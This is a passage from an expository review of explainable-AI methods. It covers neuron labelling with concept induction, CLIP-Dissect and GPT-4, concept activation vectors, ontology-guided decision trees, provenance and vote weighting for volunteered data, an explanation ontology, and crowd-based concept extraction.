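The size of the hierarchy also helps less than it seems to, because a label can only name something that appears in the tags or a broader class above it. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* that a neuron may respond to round shapes, contrast or colours, which their tags do not record. For such a neuron, ECII would return the best-fitting object instead. For example, a neuron that responded to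 sepia tones, which LIME could not explain either, might be labelled as a piece of furniture common in old photographs.

### Testing the label on new images

Dalal and colleagues applied the method to ResNet50V2, a widely used image-recognition network. They trained it to sort photographs from ADE20K, a collection with detailed object tags, into ten types of scene, such as bathroom, kitchen, highway and street. It classified 86% of the validation images correctly. They examined the 64 neurons in a layer near the output because neurons in earlier layers tend to respond to lines and textures, and a hierarchy of objects has few names for these.

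They ran 1,370 images through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. Images that reached at least 80% of this maximum became positives, and images at or below 20% became negatives. Fourteen neurons never activated, which left 50 to label.

For neuron 1 the maximum activation was 10.90, so the positives had activations of at least 8.72 and the negatives had at most 2.18. The best label was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. To test it, the researchers searched Google Images for the label and collected 233 new pictures. They set 47 aside and ran the other 186 through the network. The neuron activated for 165 of these (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the images collected for other neurons' labels.

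The researchers accepted a label if at least 80% of its new images activated the neuron. Twenty of the 50 labels passed, and two of those 20 neurons shared the label "skyscraper". In a statistical test on the images set aside, 19 of the 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to images of their own label than to other images. The exception was the "building" neuron, which responded to 81% of building images but also to 73% of the others.

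*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* says a check should be able to refute an explanation, and this check rejected 30 labels. It is less strict than it sounds, though, because a confirmed label means only that most images of the thing produce at least some response. The 2023 paper on neuron 1 states that an image "activates" a neuron when it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, and that 91% of the 47 images set aside did so, with an average activation of 4.17. But if 91% of them had reached that threshold, which is 8.72, the average would have been at least 8.0. A later paper by the same group lists the team's percentages as the share of images with any activation above zero, which fits the average.

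The mistakes suggest that neuron 1 may respond to road scenery in general. The crosswalk pictures that failed to activate it were mostly computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. The other pictures that activated it included roads with cars, fire hydrants and central reservations (the strips between opposing lanes of a highway). Some errors could also come from the image search, since a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

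### When the neuron fires for something else

Someone who reads "the network detected a crosswalk" wants to know whether there is a crosswalk in the picture. The 80% rule does not answer this, because it only measures how often crosswalks activate the neuron. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, therefore measured how often neurons respond to images without the labelled thing. For neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", the share depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts:

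| Activation required | Google images without a central reservation | ADE20K images without one |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 85.0% | 44.9% |
| Above 20% of the maximum | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Above 40% of the maximum | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Above 60% of the maximum | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The central reservation label had passed the earlier test, since 95.5% of its images activated the neuron. But the neuron also activated for most pictures without a central reservation, so treating any activation as a detection would produce false reports for those pictures.

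Requiring several neurons to respond together also reduces false positives. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to 54.9% of images without skyscrapers. When the researchers required that neuron and three others with related labels to respond together, the share fell to 13.1%. However, the group also responded to fewer of the images with skyscrapers, 80.6% compared with 99.4% for the single neuron. The researchers only tried groups with related labels, because 64 neurons can form about $2^{64}$ groups.

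They call the share of false alarms an error margin and interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong, which is a different quantity. Neuron 62, labeled "buffet", exceeds 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of Google images without a buffet. Suppose 10 images in 1,000 show one. Even if the neuron responds to all 10, it will also respond to about 123 of the other 990, so about 92% of its 133 detections will be wrong. To turn an error margin into a warning for the explainee, a system would also need data on how common buffets are.

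The margins do not always hold for new images either. Dalal and colleagues paid crowd workers to add missing tags to 1,050 ADE20K images, then compared the figures for these images with the Google figures. The false-alarm rate was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of 132 comparisons. But for "buffet", at the same threshold, it rose from 12.4% on the Google images to 25.8% on ADE20K, and for "crosswalk" it rose from 6.8% to 16.4%.

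These tests show what a neuron responds to, but none involves changing a neuron to see how that affects the network's decision. An explanation of the decision also needs evidence that the neuron's response affected it. One could test this by setting neuron 1 to zero and checking whether the network still outputs "street".

### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues also had two machine-learning systems label the same neurons. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses a list of the 20,000 most common English words and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It labels each neuron with the word whose match scores across the images most closely follow the neuron's activations, and it needs no image tags. For the second, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the tags of each neuron's positive images and of one negative image per scene, and asked what the positive images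 had that the negative ones lacked.

Concept induction produced the most varied labels, but GPT-4 labelled the most neurons:

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best, but the results for individual neurons' labels are more mixed. In the next table, the first number in brackets is the percentage of the label's own images that activated the neuron, and the second is the percentage of other images that did. The other images came from each method's own remaining labels, so the second numbers are only roughly comparable between methods.

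| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89, 29) | restaurants (32, 34) | street scene (92, 30) |
| 8 | shower stall, cistern (100, 53) | restaurants (24, 38) | bathroom (99, 48) |
| 16 | mountain, bushes (87, 25) | bathroom (2, 32) | urban landscape (74, 28) |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table (89, 16) | bedroom (65, 34) | living room (95, 42) |
| 49 | footboard, chain (89, 67) | bedroom (96, 56) | bedroom (96, 36) |
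| 62 | sideboard (21, 30) | street (25, 45) | dining room (95, 44) |

GPT-4's labels fit neurons 49 and 62 much better than those from concept induction, which did better on neuron 16. Of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels, 25 name a kind of scene, and only "bicycle" and "toilet brush" name an object. This is partly because the researchers asked GPT-4 for objects or a "general scenario", while concept induction had only objects to choose from.

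Scene names can be accurate without explaining much. The network's task is to name scenes, so "it answered 'bathroom' because its bathroom neuron was active" nearly repeats the answer. "It detected a shower stall and a cistern" gives people something to look for in the picture. But "footboard, chain" is a strange description of a neuron that responds to bedrooms, and labels such as "pipage" and "doorcase" are unfamiliar.

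A second comparison used the whole layer instead of single neurons. For every label, confirmed or not, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the 64 activations whether an image showed what the label named. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 91.5% for concept induction's 69 concepts, 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's 22 and 87.6% for GPT-4's 21. Dalal and colleagues add that concept induction's best 22 concepts averaged 96.0%, but comparing the best third of one list with all of another favours their method.

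In a user experiment, *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024) found that people understood GPT-4's concept labels better than ECII's, and understood labels written by people best.

These results are for language models from 2024. GPT-4 labelled more neurons than concept induction did, even though it saw only lists of tags and a small sample of the negatives. Language models have since become far stronger and can examine the images directly, so any lead that concept induction had in 2024 is weak evidence for preferring it now. Concept induction still has the advantage that a person can check why it proposed a label by looking up which tagged images fit the description. The test on new images works for labels from any source.

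### Do people recognise the concepts?

Before the work on neurons, some of the same researchers had tested whether people find induced concepts meaningful at all. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, made 45 pairs of image sets, each pair with eight photographs of one kind of scene and eight of another, such as bedrooms and parks. Three kinds of explanation listed up to seven concepts that distinguished the first set from the second:

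- **Induced.** ECII produced the list from the images' object tags.
- **Human.** Three people looked at the images and wrote concepts independently, and the researchers favoured those that more than one of them had chosen.
- **Semi-random.** The researchers mixed the two sets together, divided them at random and ran ECII on the result. The concepts still named things in the pictures, but did not distinguish one scene from the other.

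In each trial, participants saw two of the lists and chose the more accurate one. The 296 people whose answers counted chose the human list over the induced one 87% of the time, the induced list over the semi-random one 87% of the time, and the human list over the semi-random one 97% of the time.

Preferences varied widely between pairs of scenes, which the averages don't show. For poolrooms and driveways, participants preferred the induced list to the human one by 75 votes to 23. For four other pairs, they preferred even the semi-random list to the induced one, by 74 votes to 24 in the case of valleys and yards.

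This experiment had no classifier, so it measured how well a list describes the difference between two groups of pictures. A second experiment used a real classifier, which decided from an image's tags whether the image showed, for instance, a kitchen. The researchers sorted the images by whether the classifier had been right, and had ECII describe the differences between the groups. One list might describe what was present in the images wrongly labelled "kitchen" but absent from those correctly rejected. A hundred participants saw two groups of images and a list, and chose which group the list described.

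Widmer and colleagues scored the answers with $d'$, a measure that is 0 for guessing and rises as people tell two things apart more reliably. Scores ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 for induced lists and from 3.1 to 15.3 for human ones. Participants could use the induced lists, but did much better with lists that people had written. The researchers had already removed abstract concepts, which had been common in the first experiment, from the induced lists.

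Widmer and colleagues suggest that ECII could help analysts detect a classifier's mistakes. Participants in their study had an easier task. The researchers had already separated the mistakes from the correct decisions, so participants only had to match a description to a group. An analyst who receives one new image labelled "kitchen" has no groups to compare.

### Starting from the concept

Concept induction begins with a neuron and looks for a word. One can also begin with a word, such as "house", and ask whether the network represents it anywhere. This avoids the assumption that a concept belongs to a single neuron. A common method, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations:

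1. Collect images that show the concept and images that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. For an image with activations $a$, measure whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score $h$ for a class:

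$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the vector for "crosswalk" is (0.8, 0.6). The score for "street" rises by 0.5 per unit of the first neuron's activation and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second's. Then $S$ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so a step towards "crosswalk" makes "street" more likely. Unlike the tests of neuron labels, this calculation uses the network's sensitivity.

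The first step needs examples of every concept, but hand-labelled collections cover few concepts. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find examples through knowledge graphs. A user who enters "house" first chooses between a building, a television drama, a style of dance music and the United States House of Representatives. The program then shows examples. If they are too narrow or too broad, the user can move up to "building" or down to "cottage" in the hierarchy of Wikidata or WordNet, a database of word meanings compiled by linguists.

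Each choice gives the program a Wikidata identifier, which other Wikimedia projects share. The program uses it to fetch pictures from Wikimedia Commons or sentences from Wikipedia. For cats it found 31,158 pictures, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard hand-labelled collection. Some concepts have far fewer examples. "Tow truck" had only 128 pictures and 55 sentences, and when the researchers tested the hierarchy, they dropped narrower concepts with fewer than 50 examples.

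Tětková and colleagues checked the resulting vectors on two image models and two language models. In one test they took three concepts at a time, two of them from the same branch of the graph, such as orange, apple and football, and checked which two vectors pointed in the most similar directions. Pairs of fruits were closest in roughly 90% of trials, as were pairs of motor vehicles, compared with about 60% for sports and 10% for unrelated pairs. The models' representations thus follow the human hierarchy to some extent, but this does not show that the models use these concepts to make decisions.

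The choice of examples changed the vectors considerably. The researchers trained vectors for the same concept on Wikimedia pictures and on Pascal VOC, then compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one of the image models, the similarity was only 0.15 to 0.5. It was 0.7 to 0.85 when they kept the source of the concept pictures the same and changed only the unrelated pictures. Vectors trained on Wikimedia still recognised the concepts in Pascal VOC with 73% to 97% accuracy in the later layers of the fine-tuned version. Two vectors can therefore both recognise cats but lead to different conclusions about whether "cat" contributed to a decision.

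Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues had raised this problem for concept-based explanations in general. They found that an explanation can depend on which dataset supplies the concepts, and that a concept can be harder to learn than the class it is meant to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms reliably but it is hard to tell from its activations whether there is a pillow, "because of the pillow" is a doubtful reason for the answer "bedroom". An explanation of this kind should state where the examples came from and how accurately the vector recognises the concept. The interactive search helps users get the concept they mean, but two users who mean different things by "house" may get different explanations of the same decision.

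### Choosing familiar terms for a decision tree

Formal knowledge can also influence the wording of an explanation when a model's inputs already have names. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) starts from Trepan, an algorithm that explains a whole neural network by building a decision tree to imitate it. Trepan runs the network on many real and invented cases, chooses the question that best separates approvals from refusals, and repeats this in each branch. It scores each question by its information gain, $IG$, the amount by which the question reduces uncertainty about the network's decision.

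Their version, Trepan Reloaded, prefers questions about general concepts, on the assumption that people know these better than specialised ones. It looks up each feature $X$ in an ontology $T$ and calculates

$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log |\text{subconcepts of } X|}{\log |\text{all concepts in } T|}, \qquad IG'(X) = (1 - IC(X)) \times IG(X)$$

$IC$ is the concept's information content, which is low for general concepts and high for specific ones. In a small loan ontology with 13 concepts, "entity" has 12 subconcepts by this count and an $IC$ close to 0, while "loan applicant" has 2 and an $IC$ of 0.73. A feature with an information gain of 0.30 and an $IC$ of 0.73 has an adjusted gain of 0.08, while one with a gain of 0.15 and an $IC$ of 0.2 has an adjusted gain of 0.12. The tree therefore splits on the second feature, even though its unadjusted gain is half as large.

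Confalonieri and colleagues built trees for two networks, one that decided on loans and one that diagnosed heart disease, and wrote an ontology of nearly 30 classes for each. Sixty-three volunteers used trees from both algorithms without knowing which algorithm had produced each tree. They classified cases, judged statements such as "your level of education can affect the outcome", compared trees side by side, and named an action that would reverse a loan refusal.

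In the first two tasks, people using the ontology-based trees gave more correct answers, took less time, felt more confident and rated the trees as easier to understand. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the size and shape of the trees. The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of the 63 had a PhD, so loan applicants in general might find both kinds of tree harder.

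This study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's classification, even if the network's was different. The two algorithms' trees matched the network almost equally often. For loans, Trepan's trees gave the same classification as the network in 92.7% of cases and Trepan Reloaded's in 92.6%. For heart disease, the figures were 89.2% and 88.2%.

Two trees can match a network's decisions about equally often and still explain them with different features. Trepan Reloaded sets the gain of any feature missing from the ontology to zero, so the tree never splits on that feature. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so neither appeared in the small ontology-based tree that the paper shows. That tree split on gender first, because gender was a more general concept than being married or self-employed. An applicant who read the tree could conclude that the bank's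 network discriminates by gender and ignores credit history. The network might do neither, because a tree can match most of its decisions by using features correlated with the ones the network uses.

More general words are also not always more useful. The general term "physical object" tells the reader less than "chair", and a cardiologist may want a specific term that a patient would not understand. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, suggest using an ontology to adjust how specific an explanation is for each audience. For a loan applicant, a safer design would choose the features by their effect on the network and use the ontology only to word them. Credit history would then stay in the tree even if it were missing from the ontology.

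## Recording where data and explanations come from

Explaining an output in familiar words does not help someone who doubts the facts behind it. The loan officer in the earlier example could question the applicant's £15,000 debt because a record showed that the figure came from a register last updated in March. Celino suggests including such records in the explanation.

### Describing datasets

Publishers often describe the datasets they release with metadata. DCAT (Data Catalog Vocabulary), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, gives them common terms for facts such as who issued a dataset and when it last changed. This metadata is usually meant to help developers find data. Celino would also show it to the people who receive a system's output, so that they can judge how far to rely on that output.

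BotDCAT-AP, an extension she helped design for chatbots, adds the requests a dataset can answer (intents) and the items those requests mention (entities). Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for the last bus to the airport. Along with the time, the chatbot could show the intent it had detected (a request for departure times), the entity (the airport's name) and the source it had used (the transport authority's timetable of 3 March). The traveller could then notice a wrong airport or an old timetable.

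### From a provenance record to a sentence

DCAT describes a dataset as a whole, which is too coarse for OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. One entry may come from a careful local resident and the next from a stranger's guess. Celino (2013), in *Human Computation VGI Provenance*, proposed storing the provenance of each contribution, meaning who gathered what, where and when, and using it to judge quality. An invented record might look like this:

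- contribution 1 — states — "Da Gino is a restaurant"
- contribution 1 — made by — volunteer A
- contribution 1 — made at — Via Garibaldi, Milan
- contribution 1 — made on — 14 May 2026

A travel app that suggests Da Gino for dinner could add: "A volunteer at the location recorded this as a restaurant on 14 May 2026." The user would have less reason to believe an entry from 2016, because the restaurant may have closed.

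This format stores the useful fact, that Da Gino is a restaurant, inside a record about a contribution. A developer who only wants to plot the venues on a map must first learn how the provenance records work. Victor de Boer raised this problem when he reviewed a draft of Celino's *Geospatial Dataset Curation through a Location-based Game*, which describes map data stored in this way. He liked the underlying vocabulary but asked for examples of its use outside the game that produced the data.

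Celino also wants to give provenance to users of systems trained on volunteers' data, to explain where a prediction comes from. Provenance explains less there than in the travel app, which looked up one entry. Two banks could train different models on the same register, and one might refuse an applicant whom the other approves. Both decisions would have the same provenance, so it cannot explain why they differ. To learn how a model used a record, somebody has to test the model, for instance by removing the record and retraining.

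### Merging answers that conflict

Volunteers often disagree. Suppose volunteer A, who is right 90% of the time, calls Da Gino a restaurant, while B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, call it a bar. A simple majority vote would label it a bar.

Methods of "truth inference" take the volunteers' reliability into account. A answers "restaurant" with probability 0.9 if the place is a restaurant and 0.1 if it is a bar, so A's answer favours "restaurant" by 9 to 1. B's and C's answers each favour "bar" by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and together by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the volunteers judged independently, the odds that Da Gino is a restaurant are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

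The same calculation works as a vote in which volunteer $i$, with accuracy $p_i$, has the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

A's vote has a weight of 2.2 and the others have a weight of 0.4 each, so it would take six volunteers like B to outvote A. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with showing in 1982 that this weighting is the best possible when the accuracies are known. Each weight is also a weight of evidence, the measure that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used for contrastive explanations.

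With this merge, the app could describe Da Gino as "probably a restaurant (80%)" and add that one volunteer with a strong record had called it a restaurant and two with weaker records had called it a bar. This explanation is faithful to the merge because these votes and weights produced the result. It also tells the user that the volunteers disagreed, which the label "restaurant" alone would not.

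The figure of 80% is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

- **Known accuracy.** In practice somebody has to estimate how often each volunteer is right. If A's true accuracy is 75%, the odds are 3 to 2.25 and the probability is only 0.57.
- **Independence.** If C copied B's answer, the two votes are really one. The odds become 9 to 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.86.
- **The list of possible answers.** If volunteers could also have answered "café", and their mistakes fall equally on the two wrong answers, the probability drops to 0.64. B and C are then less likely to agree on the same wrong answer by chance, so their agreement counts for more.

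*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the same weighting to answers from several language models. It proves that log-odds weights are optimal when there are two possible answers, and that a simple majority is optimal when all the models are equally accurate. Independence is a doubtful assumption here too, since models trained on largely the same text are likely to make the same mistakes.

### When contributors mean different things

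The merge also assumes that everybody means the same thing by "restaurant" and "bar". Ballatore (2016) argues in *Semantic Challenges for Volunteered Geographic Information* that volunteers find it harder to agree on meanings and document them because their work is decentralised and fragmented. He thinks this severely limits reuse of their data.

Celino's example of the word "pub" comes from a comparison by her and three colleagues of OpenStreetMap entries in Milan and central London. They treated places of one type as a cluster if at least five lay within a radius of 150 metres. By this rule, 20% of Milan's pubs belonged to clusters but only 7% of London's. The researchers' explanation was that the British also go to pubs for lunch and dinner, so pubs are spread across the city, while Italians go for a drink after dinner, so pubs are concentrated in nightlife districts. An app with this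 information could describe a pub in Milan to a British visitor as a bar for drinks after dinner, so the visitor would not arrive expecting a meal.

The clusters can flag a word that may have two meanings, but they do not show what the meanings are, so the researchers supplied those from their own knowledge of the two countries. Clustering can also differ for a word that means much the same in both cities, such as "hotel". In the same data, 40% of London's hotels belonged to clusters, compared with 14% of Milan's. The researchers attributed this to comparing the tourist centre of London with the whole of Milan.

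### A vocabulary for explanations

An explanation has its own provenance, which includes the output it explains, the method that produced it and the question it answers. *Explanation Ontology*, by Chari and colleagues, describes a vocabulary for recording this provenance, which builds on PROV, a standard provenance vocabulary. Confalonieri and Guizzardi class it as a reference model, a shared set of terms that designers can use to specify an explainable system.

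The terms fall into three overlapping groups. User terms include the person's question, situation and characteristics, such as education. System terms include the system's output, the AI method, the data and any outside knowledge. Interface terms include the explanation's purpose and form.

The ontology defines fifteen types of explanation by what a system needs in order to give them:

| Type | What the system needs |
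|---|---|
| Case-based | A similar earlier case that had an explanation |
| Contextual | Information beyond the explicit inputs, for example about the user's surroundings |
| Contrastive | The facts that led to the output, and those that would have led to the foil |
| Counterfactual | A different set of inputs and the output they would give |
| Everyday | Knowledge of the world that makes sense to this user |
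| Scientific | Evidence from studies, or results of scientific methods |
| Simulation-based | An imitation of the situation, with similar inputs |
| Statistical | Figures on how often the outcome occurs |
| Trace-based | A record of the steps the system took |
| Data | The dataset, or part of it, that the AI method used |
| Rationale | A trace of the decision, or an explanation of the single case |
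| Safety and performance | The system's design plans, or the records used to train and test it |
| Impact | A statement of the output's consequences |
| Fairness | A statement of consequences, or the dataset behind the output |
| Responsibility | The identity of the system's developer |

Each type of explanation also has a logical definition. A designer records an explanation in a knowledge graph and links it to the output, question and data it depends on. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from an ontology, then finds which definitions the explanation satisfies and labels it with the matching types.

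Designers can query the ontology before they build anything. A query for AI models that can generate a trace-based explanation returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees. Designers can also look up which types of explanation a given system could offer. For a system that ranks medications by comparing them, the ontology returns "contrastive."

Chari and colleagues show how this works with anonymised data on homeowners who applied for credit. They ran existing explanation methods for three kinds of user and recorded the results:

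1. A data scientist wants the general rules for approval. Two methods extract rules from the dataset. Because the record links these rules to the dataset, the reasoner labels the result a data explanation.
2. A loan officer wants to see typical approved customers. Another method selects them, and the reasoner labels the result case-based because it contains customers' records.
3. A customer wants to know what mattered most. A fourth method finds factors that were enough for approval and factors that would reverse the decision. The designer records the first as facts and the second as foils, which makes the explanation contrastive.

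A query for the factors that contributed most to one applicant's approval returns the number of "satisfactory trades" and a risk estimate. Many customers will not know that a "trade" in a credit report is an account. The result meets the ontology's definition of a contrastive explanation, but it is not yet a human explanation for this customer.

The reasoner does not check fidelity either. In another example, a system recommends spiced cauliflower soup, and the explanation is that cauliflower is in season. The reasoner labels this explanation contextual because the graph records the season as a characteristic of the food, and it would do so whether or not the season influenced the recommendation. An explanation can also receive the label "fairness" by citing a dataset, even if the decision was unfair.

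Chari and colleagues tested the ontology mainly by writing questions that a designer might ask and showing that queries could answer them. They discussed the questions with two system designers from their own laboratory, who suggested clearer wording. The people who would receive the explanations took no part in the testing. Designers had to enter their records by hand in an ontology editor, which probably discourages use, though the team planned to automate some of this work.

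### From a model's output to a message

The ontology sorts explanations but does not write them. Dragoni and Donadello, in *A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*, describe an explanation graph that a program can turn into a message. Their example is a digital assistant for people with a chronic nutritional disease. It assembles the graph from three sources and then puts it into words:

1. **The system's output.** The patient photographs a meal, and a neural network recognises the dish and its ingredients. The program represents these as concepts, here "cold cuts". It adds the rule that the patient has broken, which allows at most two portions of cold cuts a week, and the five portions that the patient has eaten.
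2. **Public knowledge.** The program looks up "cold cuts" in food and medical ontologies. It adds that they contain animal fats and salt, and that too much of them can lead to cardiovascular disease.
3. **Private knowledge.** The patient's health record contributes an age over 60 and high blood pressure, which the medical ontology classes as a cardiovascular disease.
4. **The message.** Templates turn the graph into feedback, an argument and a suggestion. The patient reads that five portions exceed the maximum of two, that the fats and salt can cause cardiovascular disease, that people over 60 are particularly at risk, and that fresh fish would be a good alternative.

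The program can adapt the message to its reader. It does not suggest fish to a vegetarian, or cheese to someone trying to eat less of it. It can give a doctor medical details that it leaves out of the patient's version, and privacy rules can hide parts of the graph from readers who have no right to see them.

The first step depends on formulas that link what a network recognises to concepts people know:

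$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} O_i(x) \leftrightarrow \bigwedge_{i=1}^{l} A_i(x)$$

Here the $O_i$ are the network's outputs for an image $x$, and the $A_i$ are the features that should explain them. For example, an image shows pasta carbonara if and only if it shows pasta, bacon and eggs. Experts must choose these features by hand and decide how detailed to make them. They should choose "contains bacon" rather than "contains pink cubes", which would not help the patient. The formula defines the dish by its ingredients, but the network may have recognised it by something else, such as its colour.

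The parts of the message therefore differ in fidelity. The program issued the warning because it counted five portions against a limit of two. The facts about fat, salt and heart disease justify the rule, as the facts about teeth justified MYCIN's tetracycline rule, but the program did not need them to detect that the patient had broken the rule. The message does not explain why the network classified the food in the photographs as cold cuts.

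Dragoni and Donadello report a 49-day study with 120 users of a diet app. Ninety-two received full messages, and the other 28 received only a notice that they had eaten or drunk too much or too little of something. By the end, the number of broken rules had fallen in both groups:

| Rules that applied to | Fall with full messages | Fall with notices only |
|---|---|---|
| A single meal | 76.6% | 50.0% |
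| A day | 62.2% | 42.0% |
| A week | 40.1% | 6.7% |

The difference between the groups became statistically significant on day 29 for the meal rules, on day 19 for the daily rules and in week 4 for the weekly rules. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants also recorded their own meals, and those who were often warned about heart disease may not have recorded all the sausage they ate. The full messages added both an argument and a suggestion, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of explaining why cold cuts are harmful from the effect of suggesting fish instead.

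The study measured whether people changed their diet, which is a form of utility, but not whether they understood the system. Dragoni and Donadello did not test whether the features in an explanation match those the network has learned, and they leave those experiments to future work.

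## Explanations made by crowds and games

The experts behind the diet app decided in advance which ingredients should explain a dish. People can also start from a network's decision, look at the parts of the picture that influenced it, and write down what they see there. Researchers have asked paid workers and game players to do this, and have also asked people to write whole explanations.

### Describing what the network looked at

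A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. It shows where the important areas are, but viewers have to work out for themselves what is in them. Someone who wants to know how the classifier recognises ambulances in general also has to study many maps and remember what they have in common. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, divide this work between crowd workers and a program. Their method, SECA (Semantic Concept Extraction and Analysis), has five steps:

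1. A program draws a saliency map for each image in a random sample. It uses SmoothGrad, which measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's score, and averages the results over several copies of the image with random noise added.
2. Crowd workers draw boxes round whatever they recognise in the marked areas. For each box they type what the thing is and what it is like, for example "cross" and "blue".
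3. A program corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, so that "tooth" and "teeth" count as one concept.
4. The program builds a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. A cell contains 1 if the workers found the concept in the marked areas and 0 if they did not. "Cross", "orange" and "orange cross" have separate columns.
5. Statistical tests measure how closely each column matches the classifier's verdicts.

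An auditor might ask whether the classifier recognises ambulances by "cross sign AND flash light" or by the blue sky behind them. The program then adds a column that contains 1 for every image with both a cross and a flashing light in its marked areas. With invented counts, the results could look like this:

| Concept in the marked areas | Out of 150 images labelled "ambulance" | Out of 150 images labelled "van" | Cramér's V |
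|---|---|---|---|
| Cross sign AND flash light | 90 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Blue sky | 30 | 27 | 0.03 |

Cramér's V is 0 when a concept and the verdict are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. With two classes, it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those one would expect if there were no relation. Here 100 images contain both the cross and the light, so one would expect 50 in each class instead of 90 and 10. This gives a $\chi^2$ of 96 and a $V$ of 0.57. The counts for blue sky are so nearly equal that chance could explain the difference, so SECA would discard it. Blue sky elsewhere in the picture makes no difference, because the workers describe only the marked areas.

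An auditor with no particular question can have the program test every concept that passes, its absence, and pairs of such concepts. In one vehicle classifier, the absence of both stripes and a flashing light was associated with the prediction "van". The program can also look for longer rules, but with only 300 images described by 78 concepts, such rules could easily arise by chance. Balayn and colleagues built decision trees from such tables and found that background details ranked as highly as ears and necks. Because the data is so limited, they advise taking concepts only from a tree's first levels.

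### Tests with planted biases

Nobody has a list of what a network has really learned, so SECA's answers can't be checked against one. To create known answers, Balayn and colleagues added text to photographs of pedestrians so that the text alone revealed the class. They then trained networks to label the pedestrians as male or female.

| Difference between the two classes | A top-scoring concept | Cramér's V |
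|---|---|---|
| A date, or a date with a time | hour | 0.93 |
| A white date or a yellow date | yellow year | 0.96 |
| A combination of time and city name | no city and no minute | 0.50 |
| A combination of colour and time | yellow hour | 0.60 |

SECA found all four biases, including those in the last two rows, where the scores are lower. In the last row, women's pictures had either a white date or a yellow date with a time, and men's pictures had either a yellow date or a white date with a time. "Yellow hour" therefore covers only about half of one class. If all four kinds of stamp were equally common, even a perfect result would have a $V$ of about 0.58.

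However, the test was easier than real use because the researchers described the marked areas themselves and knew what they had planted. Their evidence that the networks relied on the text was an accuracy close to 100% on the training pictures, which a network could also reach by memorising them. A more direct check would be to swap the stamps between the classes and see whether the predictions changed.

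SECA also gave sensible results for less artificial biases. When every man in the pictures faced the camera and every woman faced away, it reported necks and cheeks for men and hair for women. With the original photographs, it found that the network relied mainly on hair length. For a network trained further on images of only lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish), it reported plates, water, and grass and trees. Balayn and colleagues say these background concepts did not matter before the extra training, but their results for the earlier network also include water, at 0.6, and white plates, at 0.31. The extra training seems to have strengthened some of these associations rather than created them all.

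A high $V$ shows only that a concept and a verdict occur together. In one of the experiments with text, "coat" was statistically significant because coats appeared next to the stamps. Its $V$ was 0.19, just under 0.2, the threshold below which the researchers treat concepts as doubtful. If coats had appeared beside the stamps a little more often, an auditor could have concluded that the network judged people by their coats. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) addresses this weakness by working out which concepts cause which and then estimating each concept's own effect on the output. The researchers tested the method on two image classifiers and found evidence that its explanations reflected the concepts behind the predictions.

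### What the crowd costs and which words it uses

To find out how many images SECA needs, Balayn and colleagues described 800 images, used half as a reference and drew smaller samples from the other half. Samples of 300 recovered nearly every concept with a $V$ above 0.2 in the reference, and samples of 100 were enough for those above 0.4.

They also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Three workers described each batch of ten images, and each worker took 28 minutes per batch on average. At that rate, 300 images require about 42 hours of work. The classifiers had only two or three classes, and a classifier with many more would probably need a larger sample.

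The researchers checked the crowd's accuracy on one task, the network for lobsters, sharks and tench. The workers' descriptions revealed the main biases, such as water around the sharks. But at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the concepts from the workers' descriptions matched one from the researchers' own, and only 61% of the researchers' concepts appeared among the workers'. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to wording. For instance, workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". Some workers were more precise than the researchers, distinguishing the shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin.

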